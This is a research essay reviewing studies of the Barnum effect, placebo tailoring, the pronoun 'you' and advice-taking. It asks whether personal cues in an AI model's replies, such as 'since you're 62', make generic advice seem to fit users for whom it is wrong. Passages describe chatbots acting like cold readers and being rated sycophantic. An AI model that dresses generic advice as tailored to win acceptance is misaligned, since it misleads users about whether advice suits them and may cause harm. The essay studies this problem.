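The students filled in a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. All the sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life". Most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that they wouldn't see each other's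 copies. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and only five students gave a rating below 4. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody.

After giving that overall rating, the students marked each statement as true or false. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 as true. All but one agreed that they were critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Sixteen students had given the sketch a perfect 5, but only two in the whole class marked every statement as true, so at least 14 had given a perfect rating to a description they could not fully confirm. Forer concluded that people are easier to mislead when they judge a description as a whole than when they judge it statement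 by statement. Someone who reads an assistant's reply without checking each statement is also judging it as a whole.

Three weeks after he had revealed the trick, Forer asked the 32 students who were present to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Eight recalled giving the sketch a lower rating than they actually had, and none recalled giving a higher one. Asking people afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out whether a personalized message impressed them.

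But his demonstration had no comparison group. The statements were mostly true of the students, who might have rated them just as highly if they had read them in a magazine. In 1972 C. R. Snyder and a colleague told some people that a profile was specifically for them, and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) lists six later studies with the same result and two that found no significant difference, although the trend in those two mostly ran the same way.

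Snyder's horoscope study of 1974 is the neatest version. He varied how much information about a person's birth a general description supposedly rested on, and people rated how well it fitted them from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Kaye, in *Valuing the Irrational*, gives the averages:

| What people believed about the description | Average rating of fit |
|---|---|
| It was generally true of people | 3.24 |
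| It drew on their year and month of birth | 3.76 |
| It drew on their year, month and day of birth | 4.38 |

The belief alone moved the rating by 1.14 points, more than a quarter of the scale's length. This is close to a direct test of premise 3, because a rating of fit measures perceived applicability, though of a description rather than advice.

People do not always believe a text more when they have handed over more data for it. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which three groups took a long, a medium or a short personality questionnaire before receiving a general profile. The group with the short questionnaire rated the profile most favourably for accuracy and depth. Perhaps an exact date of birth matters because it sounds particular to one person, whereas adding questions to a questionnaire does not make it sound more particular.

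The supposed method behind the profile seems to matter little. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, attributed a profile to psychological testing, handwriting analysis or astrology and found no difference in acceptance. In the studies Dickson and Kelly review, people accepted a computer printout about as readily as a handwritten profile, so the effect does not depend on a warm human source.

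Dickson and Kelly warn against treating all this as gullibility. People accept many Barnum statements because the statements are true of them. In one experiment, students rated a general sketch as accurate but denied that it described them as unique individuals, and recognised that it would suit their classmates equally well. They drew this distinction because the experimenter asked about accuracy and uniqueness separately. People may not draw it unprompted, since reading a Barnum profile tends to raise their opinion of the test that supposedly produced it. The woman with the sore knee might see through reply B if she considered how it would read for a 30-year-old, but the reply doesn't prompt her to do so.

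*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports the same basic effect in five cohorts totaling 2,269 psychology students, who took a fake test online before their first course on measurement. Afterwards, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. Like Forer, the researchers had no comparison group that believed the feedback was generic.

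In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 238 participants fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. The participants then read invented predictions about their own future investing, which supposedly came from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. In the researchers' statistical model, favourable AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. Their personalization rating was 0.23 points higher, and their usefulness rating was 0.63 points lower. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points below the AI ones on validity. The experiment shows that people will believe an AI's invented account of them, but it doesn't show how much of that belief comes from personalization, because all the participants thought the predictions were about them.

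Participants who received unfavourable predictions rated their validity 1.19 points lower, just below the middle of the scale. Most of the older Barnum studies found the same preference for good news. If this preference carries over to advice, cues will increase perceived applicability most for answers that people want to hear. For example, someone eager to get back to the gym would rather be told she can take a tablet than told to phone a pharmacist first.

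### Chatbots and cold reading

One critic of the AI industry takes the comparison with fortune-telling much further, arguing that chatbots work like a psychic's cold reading, a way of appearing to know a stranger. People who are open to psychics choose to attend the show, and the staging prepares them to be impressed. The psychic says something that sounds specific but is probably true of several people in the room. An audience member recognises herself in it, fills in the connection, and credits the psychic with the insight. She fills in more and more herself as the questions continue.

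On this argument, chatbot enthusiasts also select themselves, and hype sets their expectations. A chatbot's replies sound specific to the user's question but are statistically generic, and the user connects them to her own case. Training makes this worse because developers adjust models using people's rankings of whole replies, and raters with little time or expertise will tend to rank a reply by how it sounds. Developers have therefore unintentionally rewarded the same kinds of statements that psychics use.

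The argument is meant to explain why people think chatbots are intelligent, but it would also explain why they think generic answers are about them. Its weakest part is the claim that the replies are always generic, because ChatGPT chose a trigger for one user's underwater flashes that would have been wrong for most photographers. The point about training is more plausible, though in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the language models acting as judges, not the human raters, preferred replies that mentioned a user's details.

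Echoing also differs from cold reading because the assistant doesn't have to guess. A psychic who told a stranger "You're 62" would probably be wrong, but an assistant can say it without risk when the user has just given their age. A cold reader's wrong guesses give the client chances to become suspicious, and the user loses that safeguard when the assistant only repeats what it has read.

The most important difference is that a Barnum statement is true of almost everyone. A student who accepts "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" is probably right, though she may be wrong to think the sentence was written about her in particular. The woman who accepts reply B is wrong about whether the advice applies to her. Inferring the second mistake from the first requires the further premise that believing a text is for them makes people accept things in it that are false of them.

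Barnum research offers only mixed support for that step. Dickson and Kelly doubt that many people would accept "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey", and cite evidence that people can often tell true from false feedback when it is specific. Other experimenters gave students their real results from a personality inventory alongside a profile with the scores reversed. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick out their real results. Second-year students failed in one experiment and succeeded in another, where they were better at recognising their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than their personal traits.

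People seem to notice that a statement is false when they know the fact that contradicts it. Everyone knows the colour of their own eyes, and students know from years of marks how well they reason. Advice is harder to check. "Take one or two 200 mg tablets" makes no claim about the reader, and she can see that it doesn't fit her only if she knows both the state of her kidneys and what ibuprofen can do to them. Cues that a text was made for the reader might therefore do more harm with advice than with horoscopes, but this is an extrapolation that the Barnum experiments did not test.

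### Placebo tailoring

Health researchers have come closer to testing advice. In placebo tailoring, a method modeled on drug trials, everyone gets the same text, but for some people it is made to look individually tailored. Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, followed up an earlier experiment of this kind that she and her colleagues had run with 240 adult smokers.

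In that earlier experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each smoker to a standard, minimally personalized or extensively personalized booklet. All three had the same content about smoking. If personal trappings work by themselves, more of them should work better. The smokers did rate a booklet more highly the more personalized it seemed. Their readiness to change and their confidence that they could quit also rose with personalization, but the researchers describe these increases only as trends. The effect on readiness also depended on what the smokers had expected of tailored material beforehand.

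Webb's follow-up tested whether a researcher could strengthen the effect by changing those expectations. She assigned 205 smokers to four groups. Half would receive a standard booklet and half a highly personalized one, again without any real tailoring. Within each half, some smokers first got a letter designed to raise their hopes for the kind of booklet they would receive. Webb measured expectations seven to ten days later and then posted the booklets. The table shows which outcomes each manipulation improved. A dash means the researchers reported no effect on that outcome.

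| Outcome | Personalized booklet (240 smokers) | Personalized booklet (205 smokers) | Letter raising expectations (205 smokers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the booklet | Improved with each degree of personalization | Improved | Improved |
| Readiness to quit | Trend | Improved | Improved |
| Confidence in being able to quit | Trend | – | – |
| Mental processing of the content | – | Improved | Improved |
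| Progress towards quitting | – | Improved | – |

The evidence is strongest for what smokers thought of the booklet, which is also the outcome furthest from behaviour. Readiness to quit improved clearly in only one of the two experiments. The evidence that behaviour improved comes only from the follow-up, and it shows progress towards quitting rather than quitting itself. Still, smokers who received the same advice with more personal cues did more to act on it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that cues change only how people feel about a message.

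The letter improved smokers' opinion of the material and their readiness to quit, on average across personalized and standard booklets. So some of the apparent effect of personalization may be the effect of any introduction that raises expectations. Reply B's opening, "here's what makes sense for your situation", partly signals that the answer is for her and partly promotes the answer. An assistant might get some of the same effect by promising a thoroughly researched reply.

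Expectation can matter in the other direction too. In a separate experiment on web-based personalization, a personalized message did better than a generic one only when the reader expected it to. That would explain why a cue may work in one setting and fail in another. It also means that results from years when few people expected software to know anything about them may not carry over to users who have spent months telling an assistant about their lives.

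### When readers notice that a message is personal

Three experiments on personalized messages show that adding a cue does not always make people think a text was written for them, although the argument so far has assumed it does. Some people took a personalized message to be generic, and some took a generic message to be personalized. The effect on readers depended on what they believed, regardless of how the sender had produced the message.

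This counts against premise 2 and supports premise 3. A cue does nothing for readers who overlook it, but a reader who believes the message was made for her responds as if it were, even when she is mistaken. A study that only compares messages with and without a cue combines readers who noticed it with readers who didn't, and may find no effect because half of them never noticed. That could be why the newsletter experiment found no advantage for the personalized versions.

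*It Is All in the Name* (2016) compared three personalization cues in advertising: identification, contextualization and raised expectation. The cues affected people's attention, thoughts and attitude to the message by making it seem personalized, so the effects were stronger when readers were aware of the cues.

This kind of evidence leaves the direction of cause uncertain, because researchers can randomly assign cues but not the beliefs those cues produce. People who already like an advertisement may be more inclined to say afterwards that it was made for them. Snyder's horoscope study is more convincing on this point because he told people directly what the description was based on and chose at random what each person was told.

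Extra attention brought more negative thoughts as well as more positive ones. Webb also found that personalized booklets increased mental processing of the content. Both results fit the second route that Yazan and colleagues describe, in which a sense of relevance makes people think harder. With advice, extra thought would protect readers who already know a fact the advice leaves out, but it would make the answer more persuasive to the others.

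### A pain machine adjusted to nobody

Studies of booklets and advertisements mostly measure what people say or intend. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) tested whether telling people a treatment was personalized could change how much something hurt. They recruited 102 healthy adults, 17 for a feasibility study and 85 for the main experiment, and told them they would try a machine for relieving pain. The machine was a defunct electrical stimulator with lights, dials and a hidden buzzer.

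The main experiment worked as follows.

1. The experimenters applied heat to each participant's forearm to find out which temperatures that person found mildly or strongly painful.
2. Everyone gave saliva for a fake genetic test and had a fake test of skin response.
3. For a random half of the participants, an experimenter explained the "results" and turned the machine's dials to match them. The others heard that the tests had only checked whether they were eligible, and that the machine was effective in general. Both groups heard about 300 words of explanation.
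4. An assistant who did not know which group a participant was in applied more heat. The heat was secretly lower when the machine was on, so that the machine seemed to work.
5. After a break, the assistant applied the same moderate heat with the machine on and off. The difference between the two pain ratings was the placebo effect.

With the machine on, the personalized group reported 5.8 points less pain on a 100-point scale (11%), compared with 1.4 points less (3%) in the control group. Unpleasantness fell by 7.3 points in the personalized group and 1.4 points in the control group. The standardized effect on pain intensity was 0.20 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.36), much smaller than the 0.50 in the feasibility study, whose interval ran from slightly below zero to 1.08. Sandra and colleagues call the effect small, and it is at the lower edge of what guidelines count as a meaningful reduction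 in pain.

This is good evidence that a false claim of personalization can affect more than how politely people answer a questionnaire. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, and the person collecting the pain ratings could not have steered them. But participants do not seem to have felt better because they thought the machine suited them. Before the final trials, the personalized group expected a benefit of 6.7 out of 10 and the control group expected 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expecting a treatment to work on one's own pain is close to perceived applicability, so if premise 3 is right, the groups' expectations should have differed clearly. Sandra and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as a better mood from receiving personal treatment, may have contributed.

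They also found that the personalized machine worked best for people with a strong need to feel unique, whereas in the web experiment on expectations, personalization worked best for people with a weak need. The findings on susceptibility are too inconsistent to show which users an assistant's cues would affect most.

Pain also responds unusually well to placebos. If somebody feels less pain because she believes in a machine, she is in less pain, but belief can't do the same for the woman's kidneys. The confidence that makes her knee feel better might even encourage her to keep taking the tablets.

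### How much real tailoring achieves

A defender of personalized answers could reply that people are right to respond to signs of tailoring, because tailored messages work. They do, modestly. The meta-analysis *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) combined 57 studies of printed health material, with 58,454 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.074 between receiving tailored material and changing one's behaviour. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to a difference in standard deviations by

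d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which gives about 0.15. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, reached almost the same figure for people who had, or were at risk of, long-term conditions. Across 18 trials, computer-tailored messages raised physical activity by 0.16 standard deviations compared with general information, and by 0.29 compared with no information. Half of the 24 studies in their wider review had a moderate to high risk of bias.

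These averages do not separate content tailoring from cues. Hao and colleagues counted a message as tailored if it used at least one tailoring strategy, such as mentioning the participant's name. Some of the 0.16 may therefore come from the cues that placebo tailoring isolates.

*Web-based smoking-cessation programs* (2008) reports a trial in which 1,866 smokers received a web programme and nicotine patches. The researchers separately randomized five features of the programme. Three were the depth of tailoring in its success stories, its messages about the results of quitting and its messages about being able to quit. The other two were how personal the source of the messages seemed and whether smokers saw the material once or several times. Deeply tailored success stories and a highly personalized source had the most influence on whether people were abstinent six months later. Quitting also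 rose as more of the three kinds of message were deeply tailored.

So depth of tailoring matters, which counts against the idea that cues alone explain the effect. But a more personal source, one of the two strongest features, need not change any advice. Even a deeply tailored success story gives a smoker a more persuasive reason to follow the advice without changing what she should do.

The reply also conflates two meanings of "works". In these trials, a message works if people quit smoking or exercise more. The researchers did not measure whether tailored advice was correct for more people than general advice.

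The averages suggest a likely limit on the size of the problem. Suppose that 30% of the people an answer does not fit would accept it without any cue, as in the invented example of 100 people with sore joints. Suppose also that people's inclination to accept it follows a bell curve, and that the cue shifts everyone's inclination by 0.15 standard deviations, the whole average effect of real tailoring. Acceptance would then rise from 30% to about 35%, an inflation of five percentage points, compared with 30 in the invented example. The true figure could be lower, since the cue is only part of what tailoring adds. It could also be higher, because taking a tablet is easier than quitting smoking, so a small push may have more effect.

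### Advice that is wrong for the reader

None of these researchers measured whether people applied advice that was wrong for them, and most could not have done so with the materials they used. The Barnum studies usually judged whether a description fitted a reader by the reader's own opinion, which the label changes. Advice to stop smoking is right for practically every smoker, so a more persuasive booklet does more good, and the pain machine had no correct setting for anyone.

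To measure inflation, an experimenter needs people for whom an answer is wrong regardless of what they think of it. One way would be to give participants a written case to act on. Every version would include a sore knee, and half would also include kidney disease. Everyone would read the same recommendation to take ibuprofen, with or without a phrase such as "given your situation", then judge whether it applied to their case and decide whether to take the tablets.

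## Addressing the reader as "you"

An assistant can call a reader "you" without knowing anything about her, so "you" is the easiest personalization cue to use. It is also ambiguous, because it does not always refer to the reader.

### Two meanings of "you"

The word "you" is specific when it refers to the person being spoken to, as in "How did you get to work today?", and generic when it means people in general, as in "You avoid rush hour if you can" (Orvell, Kross and Gelman, 2020, *"You" speaks to me*). The surrounding words often show which is meant. *Knowing the entire story*, a Dutch focus-group study of people with chronic Lyme-associated symptoms, gives a medical example in which "you are ill" describes the patient in the room, but "you can't do these things because you are ill" can describe everyone with the disease.

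In the sentence "You can take ibuprofen for a sore knee," "you" can mean people in general or the specific person reading it. In the general sense, the sentence means that ibuprofen is a normal remedy for sore knees. That is true even though some people should avoid the drug, because general statements allow exceptions. In the specific sense, the sentence is wrong for a reader with kidney disease. A writer can intend the general sense while a reader takes the specific one, and both are correct uses of English.

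A conversation with an assistant makes her more likely to choose the specific reading. She asked which painkiller she should take, so "you" in the answer naturally means her. Reply B also begins "Since you're 62", where "you" can only mean her, and she has good reason to read the next "you" the same way. Repeating a detail about the reader may therefore change how they understand the general advice that follows, even if the advice stays the same.

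### How often people take a generic "you" personally

Salvador, Orvell and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of misreading in *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers*. Spanish has an informal "you" (*tú*), a formal "you" (*usted*) and an impersonal form, *se*, roughly "one". In their main test of persuasion, 303 native speakers imagined visiting a foreign land and learning what to do with four unfamiliar objects. For each object, one speaker described what they did with it using "I", and another used *tú*, *usted* or *se*, depending on the participant's group. Participants chose which speaker had described the correct way to do things and later reported whom they thought the pronoun referred to.

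The researchers intended every "you" to be generic. But 38% of the participants who read *tú*, and 20% of those who read *usted*, took it to mean only themselves. Nobody read *se* that way. The table shows how often participants chose the behaviour described with each form over the one described with "I", where guessing would give 50%.

| Form | All participants | Those who took it to mean people in general | Those who took it to mean only themselves |
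|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal *se* | 78% | 78% | – |
| Formal *usted* | 61% | 68% | 37.5% |
| Informal *tú* | 55% | 67% | 37.5% |

The impersonal form was the most persuasive, even with everyone who misread "you" excluded. People who took "you" to mean themselves found it less persuasive than "I". But only 58 people read it that way, and they were not assigned to do so, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

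The misreading rates are only a rough guide for English. Spanish speakers often leave out the pronoun because the verb ending shows who is meant, so including it can add emphasis, as stressing "you" does in English. The sentences in this test all included the pronoun. In two earlier experiments, Salvador and colleagues asked people questions such as how "you" celebrate a birthday. About 12% of answers were about people in general when the question included the pronoun, and about 47% when it did not. English speakers cannot drop the pronoun, so they may take an ordinary "you" personally less often than Spanish speakers take a written-out *tú*. But the participants in this test were learning strangers' customs. Someone who has just described her own knee to an assistant is probably much more likely to think that "you" means her.

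The results on persuasion carry over less well. Participants had to identify a norm, and a statement about one person is poor evidence of what everyone does, so it makes sense that those who read "you" as specific did not find it convincing. The woman with the sore knee, however, wants to know about herself, so a specific "you" seems to answer her question. The study shows that readers can mistake a generic "you" for a specific one, but it did not test whether they then accept advice that is wrong for them.

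### Why the word might persuade

Consumer researchers have studied self-referencing, or relating a message to oneself while taking it in. Burnkrant and Unnava (1995), in *Effects of Self-Referencing on Persuasion*, ran two experiments that varied the wording of advertising copy to encourage it. More self-referencing made people think more deeply about the message, and it could make the message more persuasive when the arguments were strong. Incomplete advice can still seem strong to a reader who does not know what it leaves out, so thinking more deeply would not protect her from being persuaded by it.

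Burnkrant and Unnava also found that self-referencing helped less, or even reduced persuasion, when something else was already making people think in depth. *Moderators of the Impact of Self-Reference on Persuasion* (1996) reports an experiment that varied both the copy and the camera's viewpoint in the photograph, in which a moderate increase in self-referencing made advertisements more persuasive. Given these results, it is risky to assume that the effects of separate cues add together. Reply B already mentions the woman's age, her gym and her situation, and she is reading about her own pain. Another "you" might have no effect, or might remind her that the assistant hardly knows her.

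Orvell and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on the generic meaning of "you". A generic "you" presents an idea as holding for everyone, but it may also engage the listener because the word normally refers to her. They expected both features to increase "resonance", the feeling that an idea connects with oneself. To test this, they took 1,120 passages from 56 novels in Oprah's Book Club and compared those that Kindle readers had often highlighted with unhighlighted passages from the same books. A generic "you" appeared in 26% of the highlighted passages and 3% of the others.

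That comparison cannot separate the word "you" from the ideas novelists use it to express, so the researchers also rewrote sentences. In one experiment, people rated how much statements such as "Sometimes, you have to take a step back" resonated with them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.04 with "you" and 2.95 with "people". "People" is just as general as "you", so the difference suggests that "you" does draw readers in, but the effect is tiny. When the researchers rewrote highlighted passages from the novels, "you" scored 0.07 points higher than "I". The original highlighted passages had scored 0.74 points higher than passages nobody highlighted, so the choice of pronoun mattered about a tenth as much as everything else that made readers highlight a passage.

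Resonance also differs from perceived applicability. The statements in these experiments were like proverbs, and as with most Barnum statements, a reader who feels a personal connection to one is not mistaken.

A generic "you" can also signal a norm. Orvell, Gelman and Kross (2022), in *What "you" and "we" say about me*, review experiments in which English speakers had to work out the right way to behave in a foreign land. People were more likely to pick a behaviour as correct when they read "You order your food with your eyes lowered" than when they read the same sentence with "I". In an answer about painkillers, the same effect would make ibuprofen seem a normal thing to take for knee pain, and that impression would be accurate. It would inflate the answer's applicability only if the reader also took the sentence as a judgement about her. She might then read a single "you" as both a general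 rule and a personal recommendation.

The same review suggests when this could fail. Someone who cannot give birth might react badly to hearing that childbirth is the most powerful experience "you can have", because she knows the sentence leaves her out and the pronoun makes that worse. A patient whose doctor has warned her off ibuprofen might be just as irritated by "you can take ibuprofen", but the woman with the sore knee has had no such warning.

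### Debates, headlines and peer review

*The persuasive role of generic-you in online interactions* (Niu, Mower Provost and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of generic "you" and persuasion. The researchers used language models to distinguish generic from specific "you" in an online debate dataset with 204,120 trials. Each generic "you" in an argument was associated with an increase of up to 14% in the odds that the argument changed the other person's mind. For an argument with a 10% chance of succeeding, a 14% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 11.2%. The association held after the researchers accounted for other pronouns, including specific "you".

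They do not claim that the word caused the persuasion, since people may simply use generic "you" when they have a more persuasive idea to express. Their experiments give limited support to a causal effect. In one, open-minded participants rated arguments with generic "you" as more persuasive than arguments with "I". Another found no difference in attitude change between generic and specific "you". The second comparison is closer to the problem with reply B, and it gives no reason to think that specific "you" is more persuasive.

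Addressing an opponent as "you" in an argument can backfire. Gelfand (2023), in *Yes "We" Can*, describes work by Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, who analysed more than 272,000 comments from two political forums on Reddit. Comments with "you" were more likely to be censored, and comments with "we" less likely. In experiments with provocative messages about topics such as abortion or a failed work project, "you" also made messages less persuasive than "we" did. Hussein and Tormala suspect that "you" sounds accusatory. Phrases of acknowledgement such as "I hear you" and "you're right" were exceptions, and the researchers limit their claim to situations of conflict.

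Most advice from an assistant is friendlier than a political forum, and "since you're 62" sounds more like an acknowledgement than an accusation. But a warning such as "you shouldn't take ibuprofen" could sound more like a rebuke than "people with kidney disease shouldn't take ibuprofen", particularly to someone who wants the tablet. If so, "you" would make permission more welcome and prohibition less so, but none of these studies tested that.

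The website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks, which makes it possible to test whether "you" attracts readers. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) analysed 24,333 pairs of these headlines after publishing their hypotheses and methods. When only one headline in a pair contained "you", its odds of being the more successful one were about 5% higher. The p-value of 0.044 was above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they did not count the effect as significant. The increase was 27% for "I" and 24% for words such as "she" and "his", both clearly significant. If "you" strongly signalled "this is about me", it should have done better than "she", although clicks measure curiosity rather than belief.

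Peer reviewers are supposed to look for faults. *Behavioral consequences of second-person pronouns in written communications between authors and reviewers* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examined 13,359 papers published in *Nature Communications*. Some authors addressed reviewers as "you" in their replies, with phrases like "the issue you brought up", and others did not. The table gives the average number of questions reviewers asked before and after the authors replied.

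| Authors' answer | Questions before | Questions after | Fall | Fall as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "you" | 29.87 | 5.82 | 24.05 | 81% |
| Without "you" | 24.30 | 4.25 | 20.05 | 83% |

The researchers attribute the extra fall of four questions to "you", and it shrinks to 3.3 when they control for other features of the papers. But papers that used "you" started with more questions, so their count could fall further, and it fell by a slightly smaller percentage. The raw figures therefore support the claim only if a drop from 30 questions to 26 counts the same as a drop from 24 to 20.

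Their preregistered experiment is better evidence. The researchers asked 1,601 people to act as a reviewer and read an author's response, which addressed them either as "you" or in the third person but was otherwise identical. People addressed as "you" judged the response more positively, apparently because the exchange felt more personal and engaging. This gives some support to the idea that being addressed as "you" makes people less critical, though they can judge a response favourably without believing it applies to their own case.

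### Pronouns in an assistant's replies

Research on AI systems has paid more attention to "I" than to "you". In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 US adults put set questions to a simulated language model. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found". The pronoun made no overall difference to how trustworthy people found the system or how accurate they found its answers. With "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but rated answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers suggest that participants may have ignored the repeated opening. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, compared the same wordings among 1,530 people from four generations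 and again found no overall effect of "I". Unlike "I", which implies something about the machine, "you" may imply something about the reader.

The closest experiments on "you" test whether people like it, and none shows whether it makes them think an answer fits their case. In *The Effect of Personal Pronouns on Users' Emotional Experience in Voice Interaction*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had 24 Chinese participants listen to dialogues in which a voice assistant used "I", "you" or no personal pronoun. Participants trusted the assistant more, and were more satisfied with its responses, when it used "you". A later experiment by Qu, Zhou and Chen (2022) also found that users prefer conversational agents to use second-person pronouns. *Understanding Messaging Preferences to Inform Development of Mobile Goal-Directed Behavioral Interventions* found that participants liked both "I" and "you"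 better than "we" in text messages meant to help people reach goals.

No published experiment seems to have varied only the second-person wording of an AI assistant's advice and measured whether people apply the advice to themselves, though a small one could easily escape notice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, kept an assistant's recommendation and evidence fixed while varying its communication style and how it framed arguments around the user, but they did not vary pronouns separately. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) lists health behaviour among the areas where it is still unclear how persuasive generic "you" is.

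Until somebody runs that experiment, the reasonable guess is that "you" has a small effect by itself, because its measured effects on resonance and clicks are slight. It could matter more after the answer repeats a detail the user gave, which makes the user more likely to read "you" as referring to them specifically.

A fair test would also have to change only the pronoun. The NHS page on ibuprofen says that most adults can use it. If an assistant shortens this to "you can use ibuprofen", it adds "you" but also removes "most", the only sign that the reader might be an exception. An experiment comparing those two sentences couldn't separate the effect of "you" from the effect of the missing warning. "People can use ibuprofen" would be a cleaner comparison, but it may not be neutral, since the impersonal form was the most persuasive in Spanish.

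## Confident advice and the weight people give it

Suppose the woman with the sore knee reads reply B and believes it fits her case. She still has to decide whether to take the tablets. According to the fourth premise, the more strongly she believes the answer applies to her, the more likely she is to act on it. This premise needs testing because people can think well of advice and then do what they were going to do anyway.

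### Estimate, advice, revised estimate

Psychologists measure the pull of advice with the judge-advisor method. A participant, called the judge, makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 students do this for 15 questions about the dates of historical events. The advice came from other students' answers, and participants earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the judge closes:

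Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, about when the Suez Canal opened, the judge first guesses 1905 and the adviser guesses 1830. If the judge settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's guess, so the weight of the advice is about 0.27. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it outright.

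The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and all but two of the students averaged less than 0.5, the weight that treats both estimates equally. This caution can make estimates less accurate. The canal opened in 1869, so 1885 is 16 years out, while averaging the two estimates would have put the judge within two years of the truth. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this habit of underweighting advice egocentric discounting, and the later paper *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding about how people use advice.

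Egocentric discounting is the main reason to expect people to resist an assistant's advice, however personal it sounds. It may also be sensible. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people carry the habit into the laboratory from everyday life, where trusting others too much can end badly.

Yaniv's explanation suggests, however, that the habit would not protect the woman much. People know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Consistent with this, the students who knew more gave the advice less weight. The woman asked because she didn't know which painkiller to take, so she has few reasons of her own to weigh against the answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) summarises earlier research that is also consistent with this explanation, which found that people accept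 more advice when they doubt their own judgement, when the task is difficult, and when the source seems reliable.

People also discount advice more when it is far from what they already think. In Yaniv's illustration, someone who guesses that two places are 10 miles apart may adjust the guess a little if an adviser says 15, but will suspect a mistake if the adviser says 80. The woman probably expected to hear something close to "Take ibuprofen."

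Reply B also appears to give a reason, "since you're 62," even though her age did not affect the advice. If people weigh an opinion by the reasons they can see for it, that phrase should lead them to give the advice more weight. Yaniv did not test that prediction. His method also could not show whether people discount advice that does not fit them, because questions such as when the Suez Canal opened have the same answer for everyone.

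### From belief to action

A judge can move an estimate by a year or two, but taking a tablet is usually a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that taking it does an amount of good *b* if the advice fits and an amount of harm *h* if it does not. Taking it is worthwhile when the chance *p* that the advice fits is high enough:

p > h / (h + b)

If the woman thinks the harm would be four times as great as the good, she should take the tablet only if she is more than 80% sure that the advice fits her. A cue that raises her belief from 75% to 85% would change her decision, but one that raises it from 60% to 70% would not. Hardly anyone works this out explicitly, but if people act only above some level of confidence, cues will change the behaviour only of those already close to it. An experiment could then find a clear rise in perceived applicability with little change in reliance.

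Researchers have found a similar gap between what people think of an adviser and what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

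This is only weak evidence against premise 4. Donations did not differ even between people with an adviser and people without one, so advice had no average effect that trust could strengthen. People also tend to have settled views about giving to charity. The woman with the sore knee lacks facts, and an adviser can supply facts more easily than change settled views.

Su's student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, examined which kind of trust is linked to following advice. The 227 US participants read a chatbot's advice to a fictional woman about account security or wearing a mask. The style was either precise or supportive, but the advice was the same. Trust in the chatbot's competence best predicted adherence. Trust based on feeling cared for predicted adherence only when the risk was low.

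If that holds for real decisions, the friendliness of personalized advice should matter less when a mistake would be serious. But "given your situation" may sound competent as well as friendly, because it suggests that the assistant has assessed the case. Su's experiment can't show how readers would interpret the phrase, because its participants weren't deciding whether advice applied to them.

### Sure that it is true, sure that it fits

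"Given your situation, ibuprofen is right for you" makes two claims. One is that ibuprofen is a good remedy for sore knees, and the other is that this woman is someone who can take it. A writer can have excellent grounds for the first claim and almost none for the second. The chance that the advice is right for her depends on both:

P(right for her) = P(true in general) × P(fits her, if true in general)

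If the first probability is 95% and the second is 70%, the advice has a 66.5% chance of being right for her. If she takes the writer's 95% confidence to cover her own case, she overestimates that chance by 28.5 percentage points. She makes this error even though the writer has not overstated the evidence on ibuprofen, because she treats confidence that a statement is true (truth-confidence) as confidence that it fits her (fit-confidence).

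An ordinary expression of certainty, such as "I'm sure", could refer to either claim, and so could a hedge. If an assistant writes "I'm fairly sure ibuprofen will help", the woman may wonder whether the drug works and still not think of her kidneys.

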